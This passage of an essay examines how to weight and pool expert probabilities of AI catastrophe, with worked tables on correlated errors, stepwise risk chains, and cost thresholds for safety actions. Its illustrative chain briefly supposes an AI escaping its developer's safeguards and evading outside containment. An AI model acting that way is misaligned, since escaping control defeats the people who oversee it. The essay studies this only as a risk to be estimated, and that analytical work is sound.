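If n people's errors are equally large and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) people with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 people count as 1.9 independent people, and 100 count as just under 2. The next table applies this to 20 specialists who say 20% and five generalists who say 0.12%. It uses a weighted arithmetic mean and assumes that the two groups' errors are independent.

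| Correlation of errors | Specialists count as | Generalists count as | Specialists' weight | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5 | 80% | 16.0% |
| 0.5 among specialists only | 1.9 | 5 | 28% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 within each group | 1.9 | 1.7 | 53% | 10.7% |

Critics of AI safety specialists often have the second row in mind, since many of those specialists read the same arguments and attend the same events. But superforecasters also discuss forecasts with each other. If views within each group are strongly correlated, the two groups should count about equally, regardless of their size. A panel gains very little from adding more people like its current members, but it can gain a lot from one well-informed person with a different background.

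The correlations here are invented, and nobody can measure them for catastrophe. An assessor could estimate them from the same people's errors on questions with known answers. Those estimates might be too low, because people have fewer independent facts to check their forecasts against on a question about 2100 than on one about next year.

### Splitting the question by knowledge

An assessor can break the question into parts and put each part to the people who know most about it, instead of weighting people's answers to the whole question. In the flu dispute, Fouchier would have estimated how often his laboratory's safeguards failed, and epidemiologists would have estimated how likely an infection was to spread.

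An AI assessment might use four steps. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Who judges it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, a developer builds AI capable of causing a catastrophe | Laboratory staff | 60% |
| The developer's safeguards fail and it loses control of the AI | Laboratory staff | 20% |
| Cyber defences, public health systems and governments fail to contain it | Specialists in those fields | 25% |
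| The disaster kills more than 10% of humanity | Generalists, starting from how often past disasters grew | 10% |

Multiplying the four estimates gives 0.3%. If every estimate is too low by a factor of 1.5, the true figures are 90%, 30%, 37.5% and 15%, and their product is 1.5%, five times as high. If the errors are instead independent, some of them cancel, and the typical error in the result is a factor of about 2.3. An assessor therefore benefits from using different groups for different steps, because different groups are less likely to share a bias.

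People easily forget that each estimate should assume the earlier steps have happened. A cybersecurity specialist thinking of AI in general might give 25%. But an AI that has already beaten its developer's safeguards is probably good at beating other people's, so the specialist might say 60% for such a system, and the final answer would then be 0.7%. Using the 25% figure would be the same mistake as treating the generators in the flooded basement as independent.

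Splitting the estimate into steps can also miss whole routes to disaster. These four steps leave out people who deliberately use AI to cause mass deaths, so the 0.3% is a lower limit even if every number in the table is right. The assessor can check for missing routes by also asking some of the experts for the total. If they say 5% and the steps multiply to 0.3%, the assessor should ask what else they have in mind. The biorisk specialists in the 2022 tournament gave totals that their estimates for particular routes did not explain, and nobody followed this up in time.

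Laboratory staff have the best knowledge for the second step and the strongest interest in a low estimate. An outside evaluator with access to the same systems could make a separate estimate. Generalists can also help by looking up how often new safety systems in other industries failed in their first years of use. They do not need to understand the AI to notice that an estimate is far below the failure rate of comparable systems.

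Splitting the estimate may be most useful for showing where people disagree. Two assessors with totals of 0.3% and 3% might find that they differ only on whether governments could contain an escaped AI. They could then look for evidence on that point instead of arguing about which profession to trust.

### What AI risk assessments do at present

More than 100 AI experts contributed to the broadest assessment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which relies on discussion and drafting. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the experts had the final say over the content. The experts summarise the evidence and, according to the Australian Government's page on the report, make no specific policy recommendations.

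This approach brings in many disciplines and countries, and readers can follow the evidence for each claim, but it doesn't test whose judgement is better. Governments nominate people largely for their credentials and standing, which Hanea and her co-authors found to be unrelated to how well people judge uncertain facts. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, the report acknowledges that AI's effects are uncertain and attributes this to unpredictable technical breakthroughs, economic conditions and how institutions respond, of which only the first is mainly a matter for AI researchers.

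AI companies' safety frameworks give most weight to their own staff. The 2025 frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were built around capability thresholds. Staff test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and the company must strengthen its safeguards if the model crosses a threshold. A company can follow such a framework without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. But someone has to decide where the threshold lies, whether the tests would have found the ability, and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises on these questions and the company's leaders decide.

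Researchers who build quantitative risk models come closest to dividing the question into parts that can be estimated separately. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, each risk model has separate parameters for the steps of a scenario, and experts estimate how a parameter would change as AI reached higher levels on a chosen test. When a new AI model comes out, analysts can use its test result to update the risk estimate without consulting the experts again. The estimate's accuracy still depends on how well the experts judged the link between the test and real harm.

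*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows how much work this takes. The researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts, chosen for convenience, to make estimates in two rounds. One model, of criminals using AI for ransomware attacks, had ten parameters and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had 50 best guesses to make, with ranges and written reasons. The whole process could take weeks or months. To save time, the researchers skipped steps that had at least an 85% chance of success without AI, which was reasonable because AI could multiply their chance of success by at most 1.18. With only nine experts, however, one or two people's errors can affect every estimate.

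Some researchers hope to replace or supplement the experts with language models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses simulated experts alongside human ones, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) develops a way to evaluate simulated panels. Simulated experts would be much cheaper, but a hundred of them run on one language model are likely to share its mistakes. Under the formula for correlated errors, they might count as only one or two people, so an assessor who counted them as a hundred would be far too confident in the result.

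### The argument for ignoring the probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not use these estimates at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, but there are none. The second is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can partly do this for asteroids, because they know the physics and can estimate how often large impacts should occur from thousands of small ones. No such theory covers how AI will develop or how people will govern it.

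The third way is to point to a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor say this fails because accuracy on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of skill with very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

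Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of which are not about rare events. A tournament made up entirely of rare events could fairly quickly expose a habit of overestimating very small probabilities. Suppose someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance was one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them would happen. If the true chance had been 1%, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. It would still be hard to find 300 rare events that are relevant to AI.

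They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of selection and partly because a high estimate can signal loyalty within the AI safety community. They say that if any numbers deserve some trust, the superforecasters' do. However, AI experts have since done better than superforecasters on the tournament's questions about AI progress. Shendruk (2026) argues against pooling more bluntly in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, writing that combining baseless numbers just produces "a single baseless number".

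The political part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is the strongest. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and "experts feel that the risk is 10%" is not such a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of possible risks and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk.

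A reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. The reader also asked why policies should have to work well if the risk is negligible but need not if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit other people's freedom. In reactor safety, by contrast, regulators expect the operator to show that a plant is safe, and an unknown risk counts against the plant. Part of the dispute is therefore about who bears the burden of proof, and better forecasts would not resolve that part.

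People who refuse to put a number on the risk still have to judge how large it is. A government that does nothing about AI is acting as though the risk is too small to justify action, as TEPCO's managers did before the tsunami. Stating a probability at least lets others see that assumption and challenge it.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington accepts that experts' subjective judgements may be the best evidence available, but argues that policymakers can ask experts for things other than a single probability. The climate specialists who gave lower and upper limits for tipping points did something similar. A range of 0.1% to 20% reflects how little anyone knows, but it may still be enough for some decisions.

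### Actions that make sense at both 1% and 10%

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) compare possible futures with and without AI that can do all human work, and find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of reasoning because an enormous loss multiplied by almost any probability can seem to justify almost anything. Their objection is good when the loss is infinite or the probability is a wild guess near zero, but weaker when the loss is finite and the action is cheap.

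An assessor can work backward to find how high the probability of catastrophe must be for an action to be worth its cost. This minimum probability is the cost divided by the product of the loss and the share of the risk that the action removes. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, and the assessor values each life at $1 million, for a total loss of $800 trillion. These figures are invented, as are the costs and effects in the table.

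| Action | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better testing, monitoring and emergency plans | $10 billion | One-tenth | 0.0125% |
| A long pause in AI development | $5 trillion | Half | 1.25% |

The first action is worth taking at 10%, at 1% and even at the sceptics' 0.12%, so a government could go ahead without deciding whom to believe. Much of it would also help against smaller AI accidents, which should satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor. The pause is worth it at 10% but not at 1%, so that decision depends heavily on the choice of experts, weights and pooling rule.

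Whether the pause is justified depends just as much on the assumption that it would halve the risk. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would make a catastrophe more likely, the pause would not be justified at any probability of catastrophe. An assessor who pools estimates of the risk should therefore also ask the same people how much each policy would change it.
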